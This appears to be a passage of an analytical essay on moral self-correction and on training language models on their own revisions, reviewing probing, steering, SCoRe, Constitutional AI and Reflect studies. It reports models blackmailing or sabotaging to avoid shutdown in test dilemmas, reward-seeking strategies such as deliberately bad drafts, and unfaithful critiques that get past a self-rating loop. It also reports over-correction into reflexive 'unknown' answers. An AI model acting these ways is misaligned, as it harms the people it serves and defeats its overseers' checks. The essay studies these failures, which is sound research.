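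Liu and colleagues also measured two parts of each layer separately. Attention heads relate the words of a text to one another, and feed-forward layers are where many researchers think a model stores its knowledge. On the questions, the attention heads became less biased over the rounds, but by the second round the feed-forward layers were more biased than they were without any instruction. On the continuations, the feed-forward layers ended only slightly less toxic than they began. The researchers concluded that self-correction changes how the model connects words but doesn't remove the bias it has stored.

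Self-correction also worked more often when the model already ranked the right answer higher. On questions about disability, the right answer's average rank was 2.30 when self-correction succeeded and 2.64 when it failed. On questions about religion, the gap was only 0.05. With three options, an average of 2.30 means the right answer usually came second or last, although the researchers describe the right answers in the successful cases as already "top-ranked".

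The researchers looked at how 300 continuations changed from round to round. In 87% of cases the model tended to keep its earlier text, often including the toxic phrase, and add something harmless. One continuation reported that US Soccer had suspended the goalkeeper Hope Solo for calling Sweden's team "a bunch of cowards". The next version kept the phrase and added that many people had found the remark toxic and that Solo had apologised.

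### How small the shift is

The values 0.98 and 1.03 are on a scale from 0 to 2. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so the measure is presumably 1 minus the cosine, and a later paper by many of the same researchers does call it a cosine distance. They measured distance from the non-toxic direction, so 0.98 and 1.03 correspond to cosines of 0.02 and −0.03. Both hidden states are almost at right angles to the probe, and the instruction changed their angle to it by about three degrees.

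Whether this change is negligible depends on how far apart plainly toxic and plainly harmless texts are on the same scale. The instruction would have closed most of a gap of 0.06, but hardly any of a gap of 0.6. A distance of 0 was never a realistic target, because a hidden state also has to encode the topic, the grammar and the names in the text, and it could reach 0 only by encoding nothing except non-toxicity.

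Another result in the same paper suggests that the small shifts contain a good deal of information about whether the answer will improve. Liu and colleagues collected 50 paraphrases of their instruction and trained a classifier to predict, from differences in the hidden states, whether one wording would correct an answer that another had left wrong. The classifier was right 88% to 98% of the time, depending on the kind of bias, though some of that accuracy could come from one outcome being more common than the other.

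### Self-correction as steering

In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied which way the hidden states move and whether that movement causes the better answers. They tested six models with up to about 7 billion parameters.

The researchers computed two directions for each model. The first was a steering vector, the average hidden state for 4,000 non-toxic prompts minus the average for 4,000 toxic ones. The second was the shift from revision, the average hidden state over the revised answer minus the average over the draft. The two directions were much more similar than chance would explain. They were less similar when the revision prompt only asked for a more concise answer, and they remained similar when the steering vector was built from a different collection of texts.

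The match alone proves little, because a revised answer with fewer insults would have less toxic hidden states even if a person had rewritten it. So the researchers averaged the shift over 200 prompts and added it to the hidden states while the model answered new prompts without being asked to revise. In all six models, this made the answers less toxic than a strongly worded revision request did. The comparison favours the added shift, because the researchers reported the best result from a range of layers and strengths, but the shift clearly changed behaviour by itself.

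The shift was the same for every prompt, and the model had no draft to criticise. A model can therefore produce much less toxic text without identifying any fault. This fits the superficial hypothesis's claim that models don't recognise what is wrong with their answers, but fits less well with the idea that nothing important changes inside them.

Steering can also make text more toxic. When the researchers asked for a non-toxic revision of continuations from toxic openings, Mistral 7B's average toxicity fell from 0.268 to 0.072, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they asked for a toxic revision of continuations from harmless openings, it rose from 0.022 to 0.729.

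Lee and colleagues conclude that steering drives moral self-correction. That goes a little too far, because two interventions can have the same effect on behaviour without producing the same internal state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes this point about steering in general. Adding the shift is one way to get less toxic answers, but a written instruction may also work in other ways, especially when it makes the model reread a particular passage.

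### Why repeated rounds settle down

If self-correction is superficial, its success is puzzling. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tried to explain it by repeating a general instruction over many rounds. Performance stopped changing after about six rounds on average, and after the first round on multiple-choice questions. They made their internal measurements on Zephyr-7B, which is based on Mistral 7B.

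They also measured the model's uncertainty. For open-ended text, this was roughly how much the meaning varied between several attempts at the same answer. For multiple-choice questions, it depended on how the model divided its probability among the options. Uncertainty fell over the rounds of self-correction. They argue that the instruction activates a moral concept in the hidden states, which makes the model's answers more consistent, so the answers stop changing.

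To support the link between concept and uncertainty, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from the change in hidden states whether uncertainty would fall between two rounds. It was right 83% of the time. But concept and uncertainty both tend to change over the rounds, so a classifier that could tell from the hidden states only which round came later might do nearly as well. The model also sees its previous answers in each round, and repeating them would reduce uncertainty.

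A stable answer can still be a bad one. For example, a model could keep calling the scooter plan "promising" for ten rounds. The researchers did find that confidence came to match accuracy more closely. But "not enough information" is always the right answer to these stereotype questions, so growing confidence in it would improve the match automatically.

In another test, the researchers inserted an immoral instruction at rounds 2, 5 and 8. The hidden states immediately became much more toxic, even after several rounds of moral instructions. The researchers call the activated concept irreversible, meaning that it stays moral as long as the instructions are moral, but a single immoral instruction evidently reverses it.

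### Whether the accounts conflict

The findings are mostly consistent. The hidden states move slightly towards non-toxicity, movement in that direction is enough to change the text, and repeated instructions stop the process.

The studies differ mostly in emphasis on how much later rounds add. In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that continuations kept improving for several rounds, while Lee and colleagues report that almost all of the effect came in the first round. In Lee and colleagues' results for Mistral 7B, the first round accounted for 88% of the fall in toxicity over four rounds, which leaves room for small gains afterwards.

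The disagreement is over what counts as more than a superficial change. The 2024 paper argues that if a model really changed an immoral answer into a moral one, its hidden states should move much further from toxicity or bias. The convergence paper accepts this and presents its own results as support. The steering results are a reason to doubt it because they show that a change in the hidden states can cause a large improvement in the text.

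### From a small internal change to a change of wording

A small shift can flip a decision when the model is close to the boundary between two options. If it gives "order the scooters" a 55% chance and "don't order" 45%, a shift of ten percentage points reverses its most likely advice. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found that near such a boundary, a small change in the number of examples in a prompt or the strength of a steering vector could change the model's behaviour suddenly and dramatically.

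Training can also have large effects while most of the model barely changes. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Its average toxicity fell from 0.507 to 0.191, although the weights they compared had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their values before training. In each model they studied, roughly half of the neurons moved towards toxicity and half away from it, with a net reduction. Opposite movements in attention heads and feed-forward layers are therefore not necessarily a sign of failure.

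A defender of the superficial hypothesis could fairly answer that this kind of training is superficial too. Lee, Bai and colleagues found that GPT-2 kept the weights that promote toxic words after such training, and they could easily make the model toxic again. But then "barely changed" describes training as well as prompting.

A probe's reading can also stay nearly the same while the model's answers change. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of components, called features. They ranked the features by their weight in a truth probe and by their influence on the model's true-or-false answers. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

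| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 13% to 27% | 0.05 |
| High on the probe's list only | 6% | 0.24 |

Removing the features that appear on both lists flipped the most answers, though it shrank the hidden state by only 5.7% on average and hardly moved the probe's reading. Removing the features that mattered mainly to the probe moved its reading nearly five times as far but flipped fewer answers. A change in the reading from 1.03 to 0.98 is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's decisions have changed. It also doesn't show that they improved, since most of the flips in this experiment went from "true" to "false" and the answers became no more accurate.

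### Representing a stereotype without endorsing it

A model has to represent a stereotype in order to avoid it selectively, so a trace of bias in the hidden states is not necessarily a fault that self-correction failed to remove, though the superficial hypothesis also assumes it is. For example, if someone asks whether the nurse in a story must be a woman, the reply "The story doesn't say so" addresses the stereotype without supporting it. The instruction not to rely on stereotypes also mentions them, so repeating it every round might raise the measured bias.

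In a 2024 study, Liu and colleagues put the correct answer into the instruction. The model scored 100%, yet its hidden states still contained a trace of bias. The researchers interpret this trace as bias that the instruction couldn't remove, but it could equally come from the question, which contains the material for a stereotype however the model answers.

The sentence about Hope Solo has the same problem. It contains an insult because it reports why US Soccer suspended her. Deleting the insult would lower the toxicity score but leave out the most important fact in the story. The added sentence about her apology may not improve the draft much, but the draft arguably didn't need improving.

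A simple probe can't distinguish an insult from a report of one, but a model might. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's.

In one case, representing race too little seems to have made a model's bias worse. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, asked Llama 3 70B to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word about half the time. Llama did so 64.1% of the time without alignment training and 91.4% with it, even though the aligned version almost always rejected the same stereotypes when asked about them directly. In a smaller model from the same family, they found that the aligned version tended to represent the two words as colours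 rather than races.

They then trained the early layers of the smaller model to treat the words as races. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.3%, and biased answers to stereotype questions about race fell from 46.5% to 26.4%. Representing race is not quite the same as representing a stereotype about it, so this supports the argument only indirectly. But it shows that removing a sensitive concept from the hidden states can be the wrong goal.

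A trace of a fault can also remain inside the model after a successful correction. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers pushed a model off topic by altering its hidden states, and it sometimes corrected itself in the middle of an answer. Features that were active while it was off topic stayed at about twice their normal level after the text returned to the subject. Such a trace is therefore poor evidence that the answer still contains the fault.

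Self-correction may still be shallow. Some models fail to pick out the less toxic of two versions of their own text, and some answer stereotype questions correctly by following a simple rule. The probing evidence supports this view less than it seems to, and it comes from Mistral 7B, a small model released in 2023. The steering study covered more models, but none was large, and larger models may recognise their faults better.

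### What remains when the prompt is gone

The best reply on behalf of the superficial hypothesis is that the shift depends on the prompt, even if a small shift can reverse a decision. The instruction's direct effect on the hidden states ends when the instruction is removed from the model's input, and a contrary instruction can reverse that effect sooner. On this view, the model has obeyed a request and its values haven't changed.

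That is true, and a lasting change requires training. But a change can be substantive without lasting. If the revised answer mentions the council's ban and advises against ordering scooters, the user is better off, even if the model would flatter the next user.

*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well moral judgments hold up under pressure in 23 open models that process both images and text. After a model had judged a scene, a simulated user disagreed with it up to five times. On average, the models reversed about 59% of their judgments, with rates for individual models ranging from about 14% to 97%. The researchers also used several other kinds of manipulation, such as false background stories. Across all of them, prompting the models to review their answers for ethical violations restored about 38% of the reversed judgments.

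The researchers blame failures in the models' internal representations, but these tests measured only the answers. They also applied the pressure before the self-correction. To find out whether self-correction produces a firm decision, researchers would have to apply the pressure afterward and compare the corrected answers with answers that were right from the start. Since models abandon so many ordinary judgments under pressure, a relapse alone wouldn't show that self-correction was superficial.

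An experiment could use many business plans like the one for scooters, some with a fatal flaw and some without. The model would draft advice and revise it after an instruction to be frank. The researchers would then remove the instruction, keep the revised answer in the conversation and try several follow-ups:

| Follow-up | If only the wording changed | If the advice changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to choose between this plan and a legal one to rent bicycles | It often chooses the scooters | It chooses the bicycles because of the ban |
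| Ask it to write to the supplier | It places the order | It points out the ban or makes the order conditional on a new rule |
| Insist that the plan is brilliant | It gives in more often than when its first draft was sound | It gives in about as often as when its first draft was sound |

The sound plans would show whether the model had merely become negative about everything. A second set of conversations without the revised answer would show how much the model relied on its own earlier text.

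The researchers could also subtract the internal shift from the hidden states while leaving the instruction to be frank in the prompt. If the model goes back to recommending the scooters, the shift was necessary for the better advice. If it still warns about the ban but in a more flattering tone, the shift mainly affected the wording, and the advice depended on something else.

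## Training a model on its own revisions

An instruction to revise affects a model only while it is in the model's input. A developer can make the change last by training the model on the text it produces during self-critique. Suppose she has a thousand flattering answers about doomed business plans and a frank revision of each. Training on the revisions alone may teach the model to be frank in its first draft, while training on the full sequence of draft, critique and revision may teach it to revise. With either method, the model may instead learn only the phrases that frank answers tend to share.

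### Learning to give the revised answer first

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic trained a model on revised answers. The researchers used 42,496 harmful prompts written by people and 140,335 generated by a model. Four revisions per prompt gave them about 731,000 revised answers. To keep the new model useful, they added two answers to each of 135,296 ordinary requests. They started with a model that had only learned to predict text, and trained it on the revised answers without the drafts or critiques, so it learned to give a revised answer directly.

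The training data included the revisions from every round, good or bad. A conversation like the grocery-store one would have contributed four answers. In the last, the model no longer told the user that stealing is illegal.

Crowdworkers compared the model trained on revisions with other models in conversation. Bai and colleagues found that it was less harmful than the kind of helpful-only model that had written the drafts, so the change persisted without the critique prompts. But it was also less helpful, and it was more harmful than a model trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness.

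Anthropic then trained this model further with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes it more likely to produce the kind that score well. The scores came from a preference model. For harmlessness, that preference model was trained on the choices of another model, which used the principles to choose between pairs of answers. This stage made the model much more harmless, but when the researchers continued it for too long, the model began to use stock phrases, telling people who had sent harmful prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea, then told the user they were worthy and offered to listen.

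The reassurance adds nothing to the rejection of racism, but the preference model had presumably come to associate such language with harmless answers. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and by drawing at random from all 16 principles to label the pairs. Although the phrases came from the scoring stage and not from training on revisions, they show what can happen when a developer rewards a model for sounding as if it follows a principle.

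### A large gain that may be partly wording

Bell and colleagues tried something similar with Reflect, the loop that revises only after a low self-rating. They ran it on real chatbot conversations and trained GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 of the revised answers. Half of the training prompts included the twelve principles and half did not. They then tested the model without the principles in its prompt:

| Model | Average score out of 5 |
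|---|---|
| No extra training | 1.68 |
| Trained on pairs of draft and revision | 1.70 |
| Trained on the revised answers | 4.60 |

The trained model's best score is about as high as the original model's score when it was given the principles, so the model clearly learned something lasting. But the starting score of 1.68 is probably so low because nobody had asked the model for the humour, poetic framing and historical parallels that the principles require. A model can learn to add these from 1,664 examples without changing any of its advice.

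Training on pairs, which teaches a model to prefer the revision to the draft, achieved almost nothing, probably because the drafts already followed most of the principles. The model had written them with the constitution in its prompt, so the difference between draft and revision contained little information about the principles. The pairs may also have had too little influence because their learning-rate multiplier was 0.1, compared with 2 for the revised answers.

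When Bell and colleagues put the trained models back into the Reflect loop, the final answers could be worse than those from an ordinary model. They suspect that the models had learned to imitate the structure of good answers and mention principles by name. An answer that named a principle while breaking it could then pass the self-rating, which would end the loop before the critique. They also suggest that an answer that nearly follows a principle is harder to criticise than one that plainly breaks it.

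If the first explanation is right, the 4.60 is probably too high as well, because the judge that produced it is likely to give higher scores to answers that list the principles. A developer who trains a model on its revisions and keeps the loop running as a safeguard would also have reason to distrust the loop, because the training may have taught the model how to get past it.

### Learning to leave the draft alone

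Training a model on drafts and revisions together can also fail by teaching it to change almost nothing. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using maths problems, where an answer key shows which revisions are improvements.

They first tried two kinds of supervised training on output from their own model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. One used only cases in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The other paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also repeated each method with added examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model not to spoil good work. The last row of the table gives the results for SCoRe, the method they developed afterwards. The figures are percentages of all problems:

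| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful repairs | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful repairs and right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong-right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Wrong-right pairs and right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

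The untrained model often changed right answers to wrong ones when it revised. Training on successful corrections made this slightly worse, perhaps because the first answer in every example was wrong. Adding examples with right first answers solved that problem but also cut the number of successful corrections by about half. When such examples were added to the pairs, the model stopped correcting wrong answers as well as spoiling right ones.

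The researchers also measured the edit distance between first and second answers. The untrained model sometimes made large edits, while the models with supervised training often made none.

Another problem was that the training examples contained old mistakes. As training on the pairs continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own new first answers. A model trained on its past revisions may therefore be learning to correct mistakes it no longer makes.

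### Paying for progress

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of old mistakes because the model practises on what it has just written. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model for a correct second answer, it soon stopped changing its answers. Its first and second answers both improved, but the gap between them didn't grow.

A model trained on its own revisions can earn the reward by learning to find its mistakes, or by learning to write its best answer the first time and repeat it. Both strategies can score equally well on the training problems, so nothing pushes the model towards finding its mistakes.

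SCoRe makes repetition less attractive in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a correct second answer but pays a penalty if its first answers drift from what the original model would have written. It can't improve by perfecting the first answer, so it has to make the second one different. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus for progress:

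bonus = α × (reward for the second answer − reward for the first)

A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. If α is 2, the second answer gets a total reward of 3 when it corrects a mistake, 1 when it repeats a right answer, 0 when it is still wrong, and −2 when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

This bonus could reward a model for deliberately writing a bad first draft. A model that is wrong and then right scores 3 in total across both answers, while one that is right both times scores 2. The model doesn't seem to have done this here, since its share of right first answers rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

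After training, revision raised the score by 4.4 points, whereas before it had lowered it by 11.2. Of the 15.6-point improvement that Kumar and colleagues report, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model corrected only slightly more wrong answers than before. On a programming test with Gemini 1.0 Pro, however, the benefit of revision rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points mostly because the model repaired about twice as many faulty programs.

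Each part of SCoRe seems to contribute. Without the bonus, the gain on maths fell from 4.4 points to 2.6, and without the first stage it fell to 2.2. The test had 500 problems, so each drop is about ten problems.

The method also needs correct answers to check against during training, though not afterwards. A developer training a model to revise its business advice has no such answers. She could use a judge model instead, but the bonus would then also reward revisions that the judge wrongly scores as improvements.

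### Learning to revise by any set of principles

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, the November 2026 follow-up to Reflect, uses a judge in this way. Reflect-Reasoning is meant to teach a model to check its draft against whatever principles are in its prompt, including new ones, whereas Constitutional AI trained a model on one fixed list. The model writes a draft, decides whether to keep it and, if not, writes a critique and a revision, all in one output.

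The researchers trained five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They took their principles from what people had said they wanted from AI, such as friendly answers or information suited to the reader's age. They used 125 principles for training and kept back 16 for the main test. Each training prompt came with a random selection of principles, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising one list.

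In the first phase, the model being trained wrote a draft, and the larger GPT-4.1 decided whether to revise it and wrote any critique and revision. The model then learned to imitate the whole sequence. The researchers chose the examples so that two thirds contained a revision, to encourage the model to revise.

The second phase used reinforcement learning. A judge made two comparisons for each output:

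- the new draft against an answer from the original, untrained model
- the revision against the new draft

The model received a reward for winning each comparison, a further bonus for winning both, and a penalty for losing. The first comparison removes the incentive in SCoRe's bonus to write a bad draft so that the revision looks good, because a model that does this will lose to its untrained version. Smaller parts of the reward depended on format, excessive length, and how the final answer ranked among several attempts at the same prompt.

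On the 16 new principles, another judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the trained models with untrained versions that had the same principles in their prompts. The trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. They won 66.8% to 86.9% of the time against untrained models prompted to critique and revise.

Bell and colleagues also tested how much of this came from imitating GPT-4.1. One model, Tulu 3, had a win rate of 64.4% against prompted revision after the first phase alone. Adding the second phase raised this to 79.7% with the untrained Tulu as judge, and to 86.9% with a stronger judge. A model of this size can therefore give useful feedback on its own answers, which supports the view that models recognise breaches better than they avoid them. However, the experiment still relied on outside help, because the first phase used GPT-4.1's critiques.

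### Better revisions, more revisions or longer ones

A trained model might win because it revises better, but it might also win because it revises more often or writes more. Trained models revised about 97% of their drafts, and prompted ones about 57%. Their final answers were also about twice as long on average, from 41% longer for Mistral to 163% longer for Qwen. The researchers therefore looked separately at cases where both models had revised, and then at those where the trained model's answer was also no longer than the other. These are the win rates against prompted revision:

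| Model | All answers | Both revised | Both revised, trained answer no longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 86.9% | 82.9% | 75.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.0% | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.2% | 64.6% | too few cases |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.5% | 58.6% | too few cases |
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.8% | 55.0% | 45.2% |

Tulu and Mistral kept most of their lead, so they had probably learned to write better revisions. The two Olmo models lost most of theirs, and their remaining lead in the middle column is too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen is in between.

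The middle column covers only drafts that the prompted Tulu revised, and the trained Tulu won 83% of those comparisons. It won about 93% of the other 201, where at least one of the two models had kept its draft. Some of the trained model's advantage therefore came from improving drafts that the prompted model would have left alone, which is a real benefit if those drafts needed work.

Bell and colleagues conclude that length made little difference to the win rates, which is reasonable for Tulu and Mistral. But the larger Olmo and Qwen each produced only about ten answers short enough for the strictest comparison, too few to tell whether their answers won because they were better or because they were longer.

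The human check also gives weaker support for the trained model's advantage over prompted revision than for its advantage over a model that had only seen the principles. In the comparison with the model that had only seen the principles, the judge agreed with the majority of people 97% of the time on the new principles. In the comparison with prompted revision, the judge agreed with the majority only 61% of the time. People still preferred the trained model in 77% of those cases, but there were only 28 of them, and the researchers left out cases without a clear majority. The trained model won 70% of all individual human votes, while the judge preferred it 84% of the time. Its advantage over prompted revision is probably real but smaller than the judge's figures suggest.

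### Violations and refusals

The trained models also violated the new principles less often. Their violation rates were 1.3 to 8.2 percentage points lower than those of models that had only been given the principles, a significant difference for all five. Compared with prompted revision, the rates were 2.7 to 5.4 points lower for four of the models and not significantly different for Qwen.

The benefit was smaller for less familiar principles. In tests based on medical and financial ethics, only Tulu and Mistral had significantly fewer violations than models that were merely shown the principles. The other three models may have had too few violations left to remove. Judges still preferred the trained models' answers in most of these comparisons, which suggests that an answer can seem better without breaking fewer principles.

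Refusals followed the same pattern as with prompted revision. Across all the tests, the trained models refused 3,179 times, almost exactly as often as the prompted ones. But 91% of their refusals offered an alternative based on the principles, up from 72.5%.

### When every draft gets a revision

A revision rate of 97% suggests that the trained models have almost lost the ability to approve a draft. The reward probably encourages this. A model that keeps its draft gets no reward from the second comparison and can't get the bonus for winning both, so revising raises its expected reward whenever the judge is more likely to prefer the new version than the old one. Qwen revised 21% of its drafts when prompted and all of them after training. Many of the test prompts were meant to cause trouble, so some of these drafts did need revising. But the researchers didn't test the models on everyday requests,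 where most drafts are sound and a needless revision is most likely to do harm.

A bias test gives some idea of what the harm could look like. It used stereotype questions like the one about the grandfather and the Uber, but half of the stories included the information needed to answer. The principles told the model to base its answer on the context and to say "unknown" only when the context didn't settle the question. These are the shares of right answers:

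| Model and principles | Story doesn't settle the question | Story settles the question |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no principles | 25.7% | 86.9% |
| Untrained, principles against stereotypes | 92.4% | 48.8% |
| Trained, no principles | 45.1% | 80.0% |
| Trained, principles against stereotypes | 97.0% | 5.4% |

With the principles, the trained model almost always answered "unknown", even when the story said who had done what, which broke the principle about using the context. The untrained model made the same mistake about half the time, so training made an existing over-correction much worse. A test using only the stories that didn't settle who had done what would have shown a small improvement.

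The researchers also tried principles that called for relying on stereotypes. The untrained model mostly followed them. The trained model correctly answered 98.2% of the unsettled questions but only 10.8% of the settled ones, so it may have learned to say "unknown" whenever its principles mention stereotypes, rather than to resist bad principles.

The judge compared the trained Qwen with the version that had only seen the principles. It preferred the trained one in just 15.8% of comparisons with a set of twelve legal principles, but in 48.7% with the full set of 53. This large difference, along with the judge's disagreements with people, made the researchers doubt its legal verdicts. People did prefer the trained model's answers on legal questions, but that was a different model, so their preference doesn't show that Qwen's answers were good.

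### Critiques that the reward never checks

Reflect-Reasoning is attractive partly because anyone can read the model's stated reasons for changing its draft. But the reward for a good revision depends on the draft and the revision, not on whether the critique is true. A model could learn to write a convincing critique about tone and then make whatever changes the judge likes, without losing any reward. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't rule this out.

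Researchers could test whether revisions depend on the critiques by replacing some critiques with false ones and checking if the revisions change, as Chen and colleagues did. They could also reward critiques for accuracy, though that would require a judge that can recognise an invented fault.

The problem may grow as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model has less need for a written critique when it revises, so the critique may explain less of the revision.

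### Whether the lesson carries over

If training on revisions teaches only wording, it should make little difference when the model has to act instead of giving advice. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that it can teach more in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of fictional dilemma, where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In the blackmail dilemma, the model reads company emails and learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man in charge is having an affair. Before the extra training, the model misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

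The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user asks for advice about a difficult ethical situation. To produce them, Claude first wrote the user's request and improved it. Then, instructed to follow Anthropic's constitution, it drafted an answer. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section as well as possible.

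After training on the rewritten answers, the model misbehaved in about 1% of cases. When the researchers left out the final rewrite and trained on the drafts, it still misbehaved in 19%. Skipping the step that improved the user's request made almost no difference.

This result answers part of Kamoi and colleagues' objection to Constitutional AI, because the model was already instructed to follow the constitution when it wrote its drafts. But that instruction was general, while for the rewrite the model was given the text of a particular section. The researchers would need to show the model that section before it wrote its draft to find out whether the rewriting or the extra text helped.

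Whatever the cause, the training changed the model's behavior as well as its wording. The training answers were advice to people, while the tests measured whether the model itself blackmailed anyone. A model that had only learned to mention integrity more often could still have blackmailed someone.

Training on the right behaviour alone worked less well. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved properly. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the answers also discussed the model's ethical reasons. The rewrite may have helped the advice conversations in the same way, by replacing correct answers with well-explained ones. If so, a revision that adds reasons can be useful training data even when the recommendation stays the same. An assessor who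 compared only the recommendations would discard it as a surface change.

The researchers also got misbehaviour down to about 1% with a larger set of these test-like dilemmas, but this took 28 times as much text as the advice conversations. The improvement didn't carry over to separate audits of a wider range of behaviour, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic had used test-like dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. A developer who trained a model on revised scooter answers and tested it on plans for renting bicycles could be misled in the same way, because the test is so similar to the training.

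Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations and can't rule out serious misbehaviour elsewhere. They also found a sign that some of the related training had not fully worked. After training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The difference remained when the training included good answers in conversation, and it persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

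Anthropic can't yet reliably predict which lessons will carry over. Lindsey says one reason to study a model's internal workings is to anticipate how training will shape its alignment. Until researchers can do that, they have to test each trained model in situations that look nothing like the revisions it learned from.
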